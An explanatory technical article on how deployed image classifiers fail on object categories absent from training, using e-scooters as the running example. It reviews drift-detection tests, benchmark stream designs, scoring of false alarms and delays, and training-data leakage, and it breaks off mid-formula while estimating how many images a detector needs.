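# Detecting New Object Categories in Deployed Image Classifiers

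## What happens when a classifier meets a category it was never taught

An image classifier assigns each picture it receives to one category from a list. Its developers train it on images that people have already labelled, and the list does not change after training ends. The incoming pictures may eventually include a category that was absent from training, a change known as class-incremental shift. The classifier then gives every picture of the new category a wrong label, usually without warning, and the people running the system rarely have correct labels to check against.

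Suppose a classifier sorts cropped street pictures, each showing one road user, into pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist, car, bus and truck. It has no category for electric scooters because its developers collected the training pictures before scooter hire reached the cities. Shared scooters spread quickly. NACTO, an association of North American cities, added them to its yearly ridership count only in 2018, according to the Department of Energy's *Eighty-four million shared bike and scooter trips* (2019). NACTO's *84 million trips on shared bikes and scooters in 2018* gives 38.5 million scooter trips in the United States for that year, and its *Shared Micromobility in the US* (2020) gives 86 million for the next. *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2024) uses scooters as an example of a vehicle that is rare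 and sporadic at first and later becomes a permanent part of the street.

The classifier can't label an image "none of these". A neural network computes one raw score per category it was taught, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. All of the probability is therefore divided among the known categories. A picture of a scooter rider might come out as 0.81 pedestrian, 0.12 cyclist, 0.04 motorcyclist and 0.01 each for car, bus and truck. Bendale and Boult (2016) blamed this closed-set design for the confident labels that networks give to images no human would put in those categories.

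Apurv, Tian and Sherony (2021) report a very similar case with real scooters in *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes*. They ran YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, on street images containing 171 scooter riders. YOLOv3 was trained on the public COCO collection, which covers 80 categories and in which a scooter rider counts as a "person". It detected 140 of the riders as "person" and missed the other 31.

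Labelling an e-scooter rider "person" is correct but incomplete, and a car that expects the rider to move at walking pace will plan badly. In *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments*, Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) note that scooter riders can reach 45 kilometres per hour and warn that confusing them with pedestrians could trigger needless emergency braking or erratic swerving. The gap in the training data had not closed by the time of *MicroVision*, in which Rasch and Pai (2026) found open traffic datasets that omit e-scooters or group riders with pedestrians under "person".

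Whether a scooter counts as new depends on the classifier's list of labels. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), the label "rider" includes people on scooters, skateboards and Segways, so a classifier with those labels could classify a scooter rider correctly. The example here assumes the narrower list of six labels.

### Baseline, production and the new-class share

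Two bodies of data matter from here on. The baseline is a set of reference images from the training categories only, say 10,000 street crops that the developers kept back from training. Production is the unlabelled stream that the classifier receives after deployment. If p_t stands for the new-class share at time t, the fraction of production images that show a category absent from training, then production is a mixture:

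P_t = (1 − p_t) · P_known + p_t · P_new

P_known describes how images of the six old categories look and how often each category occurs. P_new describes images of scooters. At p_t = 0 the production data matches the baseline, and at p_t = 1 it contains only scooters. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula for any kind of data shift, with β in place of p_t.

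Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of images from the known categories. It gets every scooter wrong, because "scooter" is not on its list of categories. If scooters make up a share p_t of the images, overall accuracy is (1 − p_t) × 95%. A share of 1% lowers accuracy to about 94%, a drop an operator could easily attribute to chance. At 10%, accuracy is 85.5%, and at 50% it is 47.5%.

If scooters make up 10% of a day's 10,000 images, the classifier makes its usual 450 mistakes on the 9,000 images of known road users and another 1,000 on scooters. About seven in ten errors then come from a category its developers never considered. This calculation assumes that the old categories look the same as before and keep the same proportions among themselves. The operator can't compute these error counts without correct labels, and sees only a slightly larger count of pedestrians.

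### New categories beside the old ones, or in their place

New categories can join the old ones or replace them. Cappio Borlino, Bucci and Tommasi (2022), in *Semantic Novelty Detection via Relational Reasoning*, describe the difference using two label sets, Y_s for the categories in the reference data and Y_t for those in the later data. If scooters join the traffic, Y_t contains all six old categories plus a seventh, so Y_s is a subset of Y_t. If the city turns the street under the camera into a scooter-only lane, Y_s and Y_t are disjoint, meaning they have no categories in common.

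A gradual stream can pass from one case to the other. While p_t is between 0 and 1, production contains both old and new categories, so the sets overlap. They become disjoint only when p_t reaches 1. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) built test streams that cover this whole range, raising the share of an unseen handwritten digit in steps from 0 to 100%.

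Detection is much harder when scooters make up 2% of traffic than in the scooter-only lane, where every image is evidence, because the detector has to find a weak signal among mostly ordinary images. We can therefore infer little from a good result on disjoint sets about how well a detector would work soon after a new category appears, when a warning would be most useful.

Streams can also fall between the two. *Resilient Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) uses a stream of handwritten digits in which 5 to 9 abruptly replace 1 to 4, while 0 stays throughout. Most of the old categories disappear, but the old and new label sets still share 0, so strictly speaking p_t stays below 1 as long as any zeros arrive.

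### Why a new category is a different kind of shift

Production data can drift from the baseline even when no new categories appear. Covariate shift is a change in how images look while the categories stay the same. For example, after the first snowfall pedestrians wear heavy coats against a white background, but their correct label is still "pedestrian". Formally, the distribution of images P(x) changes while P(y | x), the probability of each label given the image, does not.

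The desired response also differs. A good classifier should still recognise pedestrians in the snow, but it has no correct label for a scooter. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) draws roughly this distinction, noting that researchers mostly use covariate shift to test how well a model generalises, and new classes to test whether it can detect when it should make no prediction.

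Label shift is a change in how common the known categories are, with each looking as before. On a sunny Sunday the share of cyclists might rise from 10% to 30%. Here P(y) changes and P(x | y), the appearance of each category, stays fixed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give a medical case, a pneumonia predictor that flags 0.1% of patients for months and then 5% one week in January. Their remedy is to weight each category by the ratio

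w(y) = q(y) / p(y)

where p(y) is the category's frequency in training and q(y) its frequency now. Cyclists on that Sunday get a weight of 0.30 / 0.10 = 3, so in retraining each old picture of a cyclist counts three times. For scooters at 10% of traffic the ratio is 0.10 / 0, and there is no such number. Nor would a very large weight help, because the training set holds no scooter picture to apply it to. Lipton and colleagues exclude the case by assumption: any category with q(y) above zero must also have p(y) above zero.

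When that assumption fails, the method still produces an estimate without raising an error. It infers q(y) from the classifier's predicted labels, using a table of the classifier's usual confusions. For example, suppose a classifier never confuses its two categories, pedestrian and cyclist, and each makes up half of the baseline data. Production now contains 45% pedestrians, 45% cyclists and 10% scooters, and the classifier labels every scooter as a pedestrian. Its output is therefore 55% pedestrian and 45% cyclist. The correction sets the weights at 1.1 and 0.9, indicating a rise in pedestrians when their share has fallen from 50% to 45%. A monitor on the predicted labels would detect a change but misdiagnose it. If the scooters had been split evenly between the two labels, the output would have stayed at 50–50 and the monitor would have detected nothing.

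Later refinements of label-shift correction can have the same restriction. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025), for example, assumes the same K classes before and after the shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, address the case where a new class appears, using the example of COVID-19, which no earlier diagnostic model included among its classes. They let the known classes change in frequency and add one class that is absent from the training data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, note that once a new class is allowed, unlabelled data are not enough to determine the class proportions or the new class's appearance without extra assumptions.

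### One event, many names

Researchers use several names for this problem, so a literature search has to cover all of them. In image recognition, the usual term is "semantic shift", in contrast to "covariate shift". *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) uses the same two terms, though its "semantic shift" also covers changes to existing categories. Researchers on data streams call the problem "concept evolution". Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009), in *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints*, complained that most stream classifiers ignored the arrival of a novel class, and *Addressing concept evolution in concept drifting data streams* uses the term for new classes that emerge in the stream. Dadalto and colleagues treat "novelty drift" as a synonym. Greco and colleagues use "concept drift" for every kind of change,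 which makes that phrase nearly useless as a search term.

Open-set recognition is the task of handling classes at test time that were unknown during training. Scheirer and colleagues at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs set it out in 2013. As usually defined, it requires a recogniser to classify known categories correctly and reject unknown ones. Out-of-distribution detection developed as a separate field, with tests that usually took the unfamiliar images from a different dataset. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) judge that the boundary between the two fields has effectively disappeared.

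They also describe how the meaning of "new" changes for models such as CLIP, which match images to short texts and learn from enormous collections that may well include scooters. For such a model, an image is out of distribution if it fits none of the class names the user has supplied, regardless of what was in the training data.

The formal definitions differ more than the names do. Ackerman and colleagues classify a new digit as prior probability shift, another term for label shift, because each digit looks as it always did and only the frequencies have changed. *Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers* (2020) applies the same reasoning to plant pictures that enter a stream of animal pictures. This is defensible in theory if the new class was always on the list with a frequency of zero, but it hides the feature that makes the correction fail. Dadalto and colleagues instead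 define novelty drift by a change in P(y | x). Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, go further and require P(x) to stay the same under semantic shift. Scooters cannot meet that requirement because adding pictures of them changes P(x). As Greco and colleagues point out, the change in P(x) is also the only part that anyone can observe without labels.

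Detecting a new category is a different task from class-incremental learning, which means teaching a trained model new classes without erasing the old ones. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that covers every known species of frog, to which a researcher wants to add a newly found species without having the old training pictures. The researcher already knows about the new species and has labelled pictures of it, whereas detection means finding out that there is a new species.

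### Is this image new, or has this window changed?

A detector can check each picture individually for something outside the list, or it can check whether a window (a group of consecutive production images) as a whole still resembles the baseline.

Both usually start from a per-image score that measures how unfamiliar a picture looks. Suppose a detector flags every picture above some score, which catches 80% of scooters but also 5% of ordinary road users. In a window of 1,000 images without scooters, it raises about 50 flags. If 10% of the images are scooters, it raises 125 flags, of which 80 are correct and 45 are mistaken. More than a third of the flags are wrong, but the increase from 50 to 125 is far too large to be chance. If only 1% are scooters, it raises about 58 flags, 8 of them for scooters. That total is hardly unusual, but someone checking the flagged pictures one by one would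 still find the scooters.

The simplest score comes from confidence, the probability the classifier assigns to the category it chooses. For the rider at the start of this section, it was 0.81. If ordinary pedestrians typically get 0.98, then 0.81 is weak evidence of something unfamiliar. But as Boult et al. write in *Learning and the Unknown*, "uncertain is not unknown". A blurred pedestrian may also get 0.81, and an upright scooter rider with the board hidden behind a parked car may get 0.99.

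Other scores use the embedding, the vector of numbers that a network computes for an image just before its output layer. In the scooter classifier that Apurv and colleagues built, this vector has 1,280 entries. As a simplified example with two entries, suppose pedestrians cluster around (1, 4), cyclists cluster around (5, 1), and a scooter lands at (1, 9). The scooter is nearer to the pedestrians, so the classifier may well choose that label with high confidence. But it is five units from the centre of the pedestrian cluster. If real pedestrians seldom stray more than one unit from that centre, a score based on distance can flag the scooter as unfamiliar despite the classifier's high confidence.

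The standard tool for windows is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of values come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Dadalto and colleagues apply to per-image scores, compares the share of each set that falls below every possible cut-off and uses the largest difference as its statistic. Suppose the largest difference is at a confidence of 0.8, with 20% of baseline images below it and 38% of images in the current window. The statistic is then 0.18. With 10,000 baseline images and a window of 100, chance alone produces a statistic above about 0.14 only one time in twenty, so the test flags a change. With a window of 50, that threshold rises to about 0.19, and the test does not flag the same difference.

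The chance of a false alarm, a detection announced before any new category has appeared, grows as the test is repeated. At 5% per test, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 separate windows is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Over 81 windows it is 98.4%, as Ackerman and colleagues calculate. In their simulation of 81 overlapping samples, each extending the last, it was about 23%, still far above the nominal 5%. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay, which is the number of images or batches between the new category's first appearance and the alarm. If scooters first appear at image 1,001 and the alarm comes at image 1,141, the delay is 140 images.

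Researchers who judge one image at a time mostly report AUROC, the probability that a random new-category image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random known one. If two scooters score 0.9 and 0.4, and three pedestrians score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the scooter scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how common scooters are, but the share of flags that are right does. For the detector that flagged 80% of scooters and 5% of everything else, that share is 64% when scooters make up 10% of images and about 14% when they make up 1%.

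## How test streams with new categories are built

Measuring how quickly a detector notices a new category, such as scooters, requires a stream in which the category's arrival time and share of the images are known. Deployed systems seldom provide one. According to Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, real drift data are rare, and a company that has such data usually trains on them, so they are no longer new to the classifier. Their example of a slow real change is the mobile phone. A classifier trained on pictures of keypad phones would do badly on smartphones, but smartphones took over gradually, so no single image marks when the detector should have raised an alarm.

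Without a known date, a detector can be tested by retraining the model whenever the detector raises an alarm and checking whether accuracy improves. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, object that this confuses the detector's quality with the model's ability to adapt. Generating the whole stream artificially fixes the date but often produces data much simpler than anything in the field. The constructions below use real images and control only when they arrive.

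### Leaving one class out

The main method is to withhold an existing category from training so that it is new to the classifier. Ackerman, Raz and colleagues built this method into a testing framework at IBM. For example, "cat" could be the held-out class in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes of 6,000 each.

1. Remove every cat from the training data D and train a classifier on the other nine classes. In the paper's notation this model is M(D \ D_c), where D_c is the held-out class.
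2. Run the classifier on fresh images of the nine classes. Its outputs form the baseline.
3. Assemble a production set from images that served neither for training nor for the baseline, at first without cats.
4. Put cats in place of a small percentage of the production set, then a larger one, and run the detector at each level. Repeat every level at least 50 times.
5. Return the cats to the training data, hold out the next class and start again with a new classifier.

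CIFAR-10 therefore takes ten classifiers, each ignorant of a different class.

In step 4 the known classes have to keep their original ratio, so P_known in the mixture formula for production data has to stay fixed while p changes. Suppose a window of 1,000 street images holds 500 pedestrians, 300 cars and 200 cyclists, and the tester wants 10% scooters. The right mixture is 450 pedestrians, 270 cars, 180 cyclists and 100 scooters. If the tester instead swapped 100 pedestrians for scooters, the ratio of pedestrians to cars to cyclists would change from 5:3:2 to 4:3:2, and a detector might react to the missing pedestrians.

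The tester knows the true category of every image and can therefore check every alarm. The held-out images come from the same collection as the rest and have the same size and style. The test therefore has fewer confounding changes than deployment, where a new category may appear at the same time as new street furniture or a new camera.

### The six drift types

Holding out a class is the first of six drift types in the IBM framework.

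| Drift type | What the tester inserts | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Held-out class | Real records of a class absent from training | Known, but not on the classifier's list |
| 2. Held-out records | Real records chosen by some other criterion, such as the top tenth of loans by amount | Known, and normally still on the list |
| 3. Out-of-domain data | Data in the right format with another meaning, such as a grey cat picture for a digit classifier | Not on the list |
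| 4. Random data | Random values in the right format, such as random grey pixels | None exists |
| 5. Altered features | Real records with some value changed by a function, such as multiplication by a constant | May become unclear |
| 6. Transformed data | Real records changed in a way meant to preserve the label, such as a rotated dog | Unchanged |

Type 1 is the closest match to class-incremental shift. Type 3 technically qualifies, since a cat is a new category for a digit classifier, but a classifier deployed to read postcodes is unlikely to receive a growing share of cat images. Types 2 and 6 don't change the set of categories, and Ackerman, Raz and colleagues concede that type 2 may not harm the classifier's performance.

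A held-out image is valid test data because it is a labelled photograph of a real object. Altered records may not be valid. For example, multiplying an applicant's age of 40 by four describes nobody, and rotating a handwritten 6 by half a turn makes it a 9. The IBM team mostly used types 1 to 4 on the grounds that these are always legal data, but random pixels are legal only in format, since no camera produces such pictures. Noise also can't be treated as a consistently harder or easier substitute for a new class. In the IBM experiments, random images were on average harder to detect than held-out digits but slightly easier than held-out CIFAR-10 classes.

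### One broad category gives way to another

In the second construction, the new category replaces the old ones instead of joining them. The classifier in *Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers* is trained on one broad category, such as animals, and then receives 120 batches of 16 images. The first 59 batches contain only animals. Plants appear alongside animals from batch 60, and from batch 80 onwards every image is a plant, so the stream no longer shares any labels with the training data.

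The paper repeats this for 15 pairs of categories. Animals are replaced by plants, fruit, fungus, fabric, garments, music, weapons or tools; plants by animals, fruit or fungus; and music by tools, weapons, fabric or garments. Each stream ends with at least 41 batches containing only the new category, so even a poor detector has a good chance of eventually raising an alarm. Both methods in the paper detected all 15 replacements, so they can be compared only on their delays and false alarms.

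To simulate "class prior drift", Cerqueira and colleagues select one label and, after the onset, drop each instance with that label from the stream with probability p_skip. If the class made up 20% of the data and p_skip is 0.8, its share falls to 0.04 / 0.84, or about 4.8%, and the shares of the other classes grow in proportion. This is label shift, because the classifier already knows every class in the stream. The benchmark's other three drift types swap one existing label for another, shuffle the order of the features, or discard instances with a high value of some feature, and none of them adds a category either. Its rankings of 14 detectors are therefore weak evidence of how well they would detect a new category such as scooters. The same method could simulate a new category if it dropped every instance of a class before the onset and none afterwards, provided the classifier stopped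 learning at the onset, but in the published benchmark the classifier keeps training on labelled instances throughout.

### Schedules for the new-class share

How fast p rises matters as much as which class arrives. For their streams of handwritten digits, Ackerman and colleagues (the 2020 paper on drift and outliers) used 100 batches of 20 images. The held-out digit is absent from batches 1 to 50. From batch 51 its share p_j in batch j follows one of eight schedules, which fall into four families:

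- Sudden: p_j = c for all j ≥ 51, with c = 0.25, 0.5 or 1.
- Linear ramp: p_j = 0.05 · (j − 50), which reaches 1 at batch 70 and stays there. A second version stops at 0.5.
- Slow ramp: p_j = 0.05 · ⌈(j − 50) / 3⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, so the share rises by five percentage points every three batches.
- Appearance and disappearance: p_j = c for batches 51 to 65 and 0 from batch 66, with c = 0.5 or 1.

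Each batch has 20 images, so five percentage points is one image. Over the five batches ending with batch 55, the linear ramp adds an average of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 images of new digits, and the slow ramp adds 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 7. A sudden full replacement adds 100. The slow ramp never completes the replacement, reaching only 85% at batch 100. In a schedule with a disappearance, the new category appears and then vanishes, as hire scooters would if a trial ended after a few weeks. This tests whether the alarm is raised while images of the new category are still arriving.

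The animal and plant streams use only two schedules: a sudden one, with p = 1 from batch 60, and a linear one, with p_t = (t − 59) / 21 from batch 60 to batch 80. Cerqueira and colleagues define their ramp for each instance, as p(t) = (t − d_s) / w, where the drift starts at d_s and has width w.

All eight digit schedules are fast compared with changes on a city street. The slow ramp climbs to 85% over 1,000 images, which a camera that records 10,000 road users a day would collect in less than two and a half hours. A new kind of vehicle might stay at 1% or 2% of traffic for months, but none of the schedules holds the share that low for long. The leave-one-class-out procedure covers low shares better because the tester can hold p at any level and repeat the test there.

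### Scoring the alarms

The simplest measure is the smallest share detected. In the IBM framework, a detector "consistently" detects a given share if it raises an alarm in at least half of the 50 or more runs at that level. This standard is lenient, because a detector can pass at 7% and still miss a 7% share in up to half of the runs. The figure also means little without the window size, because a larger window makes the same share easier to detect. If a detector never detects a class, that class has no smallest share, so an average over classes has to omit the worst case.

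The two 2020 papers count detection delay differently. If plants first appear in batch 60 and the alarm comes in batch 66, *Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers* reports a delay of 7 in its results, because it counts the batch of arrival. The plots of the digit experiments start from zero and would show 6. Average delays leave out runs without a detection, so a detector that catches only the easy cases can have a short average delay. Cerqueira and colleagues note the same problem with their own measure, which divides the delay by the longest delay the tester would accept, and they advise reading it alongside the proportion of drifts detected.

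These papers use "false-alarm rate" in at least three senses. A detector might raise three false alarms in a run and then detect the new class correctly.

- *Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers* divides the false alarms by all the alarms that count, which gives 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If there was no alarm at all, the rate is undefined.
- In the digit experiments, the rate is the proportion of repetitions with an alarm before the change, so this run adds one to the count however many alarms it contained.
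- Cerqueira and colleagues count false alarms per unit of stream, for example three per 10,000 instances.

Is a quick detector with a few false alarms better than a slow one with none? The IBM authors proposed a loss function to put both on one scale and to take account of how much of the new class there was to notice. Let t_s be the batch in which the new category first appears, t_d the batch of the alarm, and n = t_d − t_s + 1 the number of batches from arrival to alarm, counting both. Let p_j be the new-class share in the j-th of those batches. Then

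loss = C1, for a false alarm (t_d < t_s)

loss = C2, if the detector never raises an alarm

loss = C2 − κ · C2 / ∏ (1 + p_j)^((n − j)/n), with the product over j = 1 to n, for a correct detection

C1 and C2 are negative, and a loss closer to zero is better. The constant κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much credit a correct detection can receive. With κ = 1, an alarm in the first batch has a loss of zero. With κ = 0.5 and C2 = −0.5, even that perfect result has a loss of −0.25. The exponent (n − j)/n is largest for the earliest batches, since the detector has had the most opportunities to act on them, and it is zero for the batch in which the detector raises the alarm.

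Take a sudden full replacement caught on the seventh batch, with C2 = −0.5 and κ = 1. Every p_j is 1, so every factor is a power of 2. The exponents are 6/7, 5/7, 4/7, 3/7, 2/7, 1/7 and 0, which add up to 3. The product is 2³ = 8, and

loss = −0.5 + 0.5 / 8 = −0.4375

On the linear ramp, the shares in the first seven batches rise from only 1/21 to 7/21 in steps of 1/21, so the product is about 1.42 and the loss about −0.149. The delay is the same, but the penalty is about a third as large because the detector had received far fewer plants.

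The adjustment for share is sensible, but the penalty rises oddly fast with delay. In the sudden case the product is 2^((n − 1)/2), so an alarm after seven batches, or 112 images, incurs 87.5% of the penalty for never raising one, though few operators would consider those two outcomes nearly equal.

False alarms then add to the total. In the animal and plant experiments, where C1 and C2 are both −0.5, one false alarm followed by a correct detection on the seventh batch of a sudden change scores −0.9375, while a detector that never raises an alarm scores −0.5. In the digit experiments, the penalties are −1,000 for a false alarm and −250 for a miss, so a false alarm counts as much as four misses. A ranking by this loss depends heavily on such choices. Plots of the animal and plant results over a range of penalties show that each of the two methods scores better than the other for some penalties.

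### The choice of held-out class

Results on these streams vary a great deal depending on which class is held out. With a simple digit classifier, Ackerman, Raz and colleagues could detect one held-out digit once it made up 2% of the stream, but another had to reach 7%. On CIFAR-10, they never detected cars when the model had been trained without them.

In an experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), a network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. The features it used to separate cats from trucks did not separate cats from dogs, so the embeddings of the dogs fell almost entirely among those of the cats. A distance score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. This suggests that how new a class looks depends on the classes used in training as well as on the class itself.

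In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) examined the protocol by holding out each class of three image collections in turn and checking how often the AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning that the "new" images looked more ordinary than the known ones. This happened for 3% of the held-out classes in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 43% in CIFAR-10, averaged over three detectors working on raw pixels. They also propose a check that needs no training, which is to find each image's nearest neighbours and calculate the share that belong to another class. The average share was 24% for Fashion-MNIST and 76% for CIFAR-10. They argue that where this share is high, scores from the protocol are not evidence that a detector can recognise unfamiliar images in general.

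Their warning applies less strictly to windows than to single images. They used pixels and codes from a network trained without labels, and a trained classifier usually separates its known classes much better than either does. A two-sample test such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov also responds to a difference in either direction, so a new class can still trigger it by scoring as more typical than the known classes do. A window test fails when the new class's scores are distributed like those of the known classes, as the dogs' nearly were. Since scooter riders look a lot like pedestrians, results on the hardest held-out classes probably predict how well they will be detected better than the average over ten classes does.

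### Other ways in which the streams differ from deployment

Taking the new category from a different dataset avoids that overlap but introduces another problem. The replacement pairs in *Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers* come from different image datasets, which can differ in background, framing, resolution and compression as well as in what they show. A detector might react to any of these differences. A useful control would be to test it on known categories in the style of the new data, such as familiar animals photographed in the same way as the new plants. If the detector raises an alarm on these images too, it is reacting to covariate shift.

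The tester also knows the share of new-category images and when they start to appear, which an operator does not. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) describes the deployment stream as the same kind of mixture, but with an unknown proportion of unfamiliar images. A fixed start time makes it easy to accidentally tune a detector to the test. In the animal and plant streams, the older of the two methods compares the two halves of a sliding window of 40 batches, so it cannot run until batch 40. Plants arrive at batch 60, which leaves only 20 tests in which a false alarm could occur. The paper itself warns that streams in this field are often too short, and that one false alarm per 100 observations may look acceptable in an experiment, although a real system would need something like one per 5,000. Cerqueira and colleagues reduce the problem of the fixed start by choosing a random start between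 50% and 80% of the way through the data, and repeating this 50 times.

Both groups assemble their streams in random order. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffle the data to remove any drift already present, and acknowledge that this also destroys the natural time order. On a real street, one scooter rider may fill a dozen consecutive frames, and a sunny Saturday may bring more riders than the rest of the week. Such images are not independent, so a test calibrated on shuffled data can raise more false alarms in the field than its nominal rate. The 50 repetitions of each digit stream all draw from one fixed set of classifier outputs, so their spread reflects random sampling but not how much a retrained classifier would differ.

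### When the network has already seen the "new" class

A class withheld from the training set is new to the classifier only if the classifier learned everything from that set. Many current classifiers start from a network pretrained on a much larger collection, which may well include the withheld class. For example, *Learning After Model Deployment* (Kaymak, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies streams in which new classes appear after deployment, using embeddings from a frozen pretrained network.

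Pretraining on the supposedly new categories can make detection look easier than it is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compared 54 models on telling the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1K from other categories in the larger ImageNet-21K. The best models had pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so they had already seen the "new" categories. Their AUROC jumped, while their accuracy on the known categories hardly changed. Similarly, *In or Out?* (2023) found that most models and methods did better on test classes that ImageNet-21K contains than on those it lacks. This is weak evidence on its own, because the two groups had only 9 and 55 classes and differed in difficulty. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that models also did better at ordinary classification when their pretraining data contained near-identical copies of test images. It adds that developers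 of vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, tend not to disclose their training data fully, so outsiders usually can't tell which images leaked.

A leak at a later stage has the opposite effect. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, in an audit of a detector on scanned documents. The new class was meant to be "memo", but memos were still in the training set and among the reference documents used to define familiar data, so the detector correctly ranked them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained, the AUROC for the same class was 0.911. The retraining repeated only fine-tuning, the last stage, so anything the base network had learned about memos in pretraining remained.

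The paper offers a test for this kind of leak that doesn't require retraining the network. If a simple classifier with access to the true labels separates the "new" class almost perfectly, but no score computed without labels gets above an AUROC of 0.65, the class was probably never removed. In controlled trials, the test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 clean set-ups. It can't detect pretraining overlap that raises the scores, because it only flags classes on which detectors that don't use labels do poorly.

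The most thorough remedy is to repeat the pretraining without the new classes. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) describes a network that Kim and colleagues released in 2022 for this purpose. They removed 389 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes because these resembled classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, three common test collections, and pretrained on the other 611. The resulting network is a weaker starting point, and hardly anyone could do the same for a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images. Pretraining without labels, as in the DINOv2 network that Kaymak and colleagues use, excludes the class names, but the training images may still show the classes. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) recommends testing on specialised material such as pathology slides or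 satellite images, which general web collections are less likely to include.

Whether overlap spoils a test depends on what the test is for. A test with overlap is realistic if an operator will deploy a pretrained network and scooters were already common when its developers collected the data, because the network has useful features for scooters even though "scooter" is not on its list of labels. The same test overestimates how well the network will detect an object invented after pretraining. *OODBench* (2026) argues that test categories can no longer be assumed absent from the training data of vision-language models, and that collecting rare categories does not guarantee that any of them are new to the model.

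*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines novelty separately for each model. It measures how well a model matches an image with the name of what it shows. If the score does not exceed a threshold set for that model, the concept counts as unknown to it. The paper sets the threshold on 2,000 ordinary images so that only about 5% of such images would match any of the benchmark's concepts by accident. Across 37 models, recognition rates on the full set of 30,752 images ranged from 1.3% to 79.8%, and models released in 2025 did slightly worse on average than those from 2024. The same image in a test stream can therefore be new to one model and familiar to another.

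The benchmark's definition measures whether a model recognizes a concept, not whether the model was exposed to it, and a model may fail on a concept that appeared thousands of times in its pretraining data. More than half of the images in the full set came from image generators rather than the web. Still, one of the benchmark's seven categories covers concepts affected by the passage of time, and it supplies 3,972 of the 14,285 images in the harder subset, more than any other category. Objects that first appeared after a model's training data ended are the only kind of new category that can't have been in that data.

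## What theory says can and cannot be detected

What a detector can notice depends on how the number it monitors, such as confidence, behaves on images of the new category. Let F_known be the distribution of the number over images of the old categories, and F_new its distribution over images of the new one. At a new-class share of p, the numbers from production follow the same kind of mixture as the images do:

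F_production = (1 − p) · F_known + p · F_new

If F_new is the same as F_known, the mixture equals F_known for every value of p, even if scooters make up half the traffic. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would then raise an alarm 5% of the time, whether or not scooters are present. Its power, the probability that it detects a real change, can't exceed its false-alarm rate, however large the window. *Learning to Test* (2026), a paper on detecting dynamic instability, similarly argues that if two systems produce observable data with the same distribution, any test rejects equally often under both.

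This limit applies to the monitored number, not the images. The dogs that one network embedded among the cats might be well separated from them in another network's embeddings. Ackerman and colleagues accept the limit for their own confidence monitor, which will probably miss a change in the images that doesn't affect the classifier's output. Stable output is usually desirable, but they point out that steady confidence on an unseen class would be bad, because the classifier can never label that class correctly.

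A test can also lose power if it measures only one feature of the distribution. Suppose known road users all get a confidence near 0.9, while half the scooters get 0.8 and the other half get 1.0. The average stays at 0.9, so a test of the average will almost certainly miss the change. A test that compares whole distributions, such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov, can detect the extra values at both ends. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, state more generally that a procedure designed for the mean or the spread is not guaranteed to detect changes that leave that quantity the same. They also prove that reducing an image to a score usually discards some of the evidence. The only score that keeps all of it is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an image is after the change than before. Nobody can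 calculate this ratio in advance for an unseen category.

### How many images a detector needs

Most useful scores fall between the extremes, with distributions for new and known images that overlap but are not identical. Suppose a score flags 60% of scooters and 5% of known road users. Among 10,000 images with p = 2%, it flags 120 of the 200 scooters and 490 of the 9,800 other road users. Only about 20% of the 610 flags are right, so someone checking them would look at about five images for every scooter found and would never see the other 80 scooters.

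For a window, what matters is the flag rate, which rises from q₀ = 5% to q₁ = 5% + 55% × p. At p = 2% that is 6.1%. The number of images needed to tell the two rates apart is roughly

n = [ (1.645 · √(q₀(1 − q₀)) + 0.842 · √(q₁(1 − q₁))) / (q₁ − q₀) ]²

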